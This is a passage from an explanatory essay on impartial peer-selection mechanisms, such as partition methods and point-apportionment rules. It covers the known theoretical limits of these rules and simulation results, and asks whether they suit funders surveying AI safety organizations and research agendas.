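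The proof is short for two people and one prize. Suppose Ann and Ben nominate each other, and the rule gives the prize to Ann. If Ben withdraws his nomination, impartiality means that this can't change his own result, so he still loses. Ann then wins with no nominations, although Ben has one. Alon and colleagues showed that the problem remains for any number of winners up to everyone but one person.

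Splitting people into two groups at random guarantees that the winners receive, on average, at least a quarter of the nominations that the most popular possible set of winners would have. For a single prize, the figure is a quarter because each nomination has a one-in-two chance of crossing between groups, and a coin toss then decides which group provides the winner. The guarantee approaches 100% as the number of winners grows, if the number of groups grows too. In *Optimal Impartial Selection*, Fischer and Klimm found a more complicated random rule that guarantees half for a single prize, and proved that no impartial rule can do better.

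*Impartial Nominations for a Prize* (Holzman and Moulin, 2013) considers a single prize for which each person must nominate exactly one other person. It proves that if an impartial rule always gives the prize to someone whom everyone else nominates, it must sometimes give it to someone whom nobody nominates. It also shows that an impartial rule has to take account of who cast each vote, so the organizer can't simply count anonymous ballots. Under the partition method, though, the organizer only has to know which group each rater belongs to, which limits the loss of privacy.

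These results assume that somebody must win. A donor willing to keep the money can avoid the problem by funding every organization whose outsider mean is above a bar set in advance. F's staff can't affect F's outsider mean or the bar, so deleting self-ratings is enough to make this rule impartial. The incentive to mark down rivals returns if too many organizations pass the bar and the donor has to choose among them. Adjusting for rater generosity also creates a small loophole, because the marks F's staff give other organizations affect how generous F's raters appear.

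### The cost in simulations

The guarantees cover the worst case, and partition rules usually do much better. Aziz, Lev and colleagues (2016), in *Strategyproof Peer Selection using Randomization, Partitioning, and Apportionment*, simulated a grant round modelled on a US National Science Foundation pilot in which applicants reviewed each other's proposals. The simulation had 130 proposals in four groups and typically chose 30 winners.

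An improved version of the method lets the ratings decide how many winners each group gets. Each rater divides one point among the proposals they review, all from other groups, and each group wins places in proportion to the points it receives. The rule is still impartial because every rater gives away exactly one point and so can't change their own group's total. A lottery settles fractions of a place.

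When everyone was honest, the improved method picked about one more proposal from outside the top group on average than simply choosing the 30 highest scores did, and at most two more. The ordinary partition method missed about one more top proposal than the improved method. This small loss of accuracy is worth accepting if many applicants would otherwise cheat.

But Aziz and colleagues assumed that all reviewers see the same true order of merit, with some random error, whereas AI safety researchers disagree about what merit is. A group of 32 or 33 proposals is also likely to contain a fair share of the good ones, while a group of three organizations can easily contain all or none of them.

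### Whether impartial rules suit AI safety

Impartial rules are designed for raters who each belong to one item and care only whether that item wins. AI safety researchers often have several ties. Nick Fitz, for example, held senior positions at four organizations, and all four would have to be in the same group to keep him from rating a rival of any of them. Aziz and colleagues suggest putting people who might collude in the same group. But if F shares an adviser with J, and J shares one with K, then F, J and K must all be in the same group. In a field this closely connected, most organizations could end up in one group, with hardly anyone left to rate them.

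If allies stay in different groups, they can trade favours. F's staff can help J win in the second group while J's staff help F win in the first. Alon and colleagues proved that if a rule prevents any two people from both gaining this way, it can't guarantee much better results than choosing winners at random.

Researchers also care about who else gets funded. An interpretability researcher at F may want J to get money because J works on interpretability too. Olckers and Walsh describe a similar problem in a study of business grants in India, where entrepreneurs ranked friends and relatives higher, especially when the rankings could affect who received a grant.

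Grouping organizations by agenda would prevent interpretability researchers from helping each other, but it would also exclude most of the people who understand interpretability from rating that work. Under the ordinary partition method, the organizer would also have to decide in advance how many interpretability organizations should win, which is close to what many donors want to learn from the survey.

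The rules don't address sincere contempt for rival agendas either. A researcher who honestly thinks interpretability is useless will give it a 1 under any rule. Once raters can't affect their own result, selfish ones have no reason to lie, but they also have no reason to rate carefully. Stelmakh and colleagues cite research suggesting that reviewers put in less effort under impartial rules.

The partition method is therefore a poor fit for most surveys of agendas. It would be more useful in a large grant round where the funder has a fixed budget, applicants assess each other's proposals, and most applicants have a stake in only one proposal.
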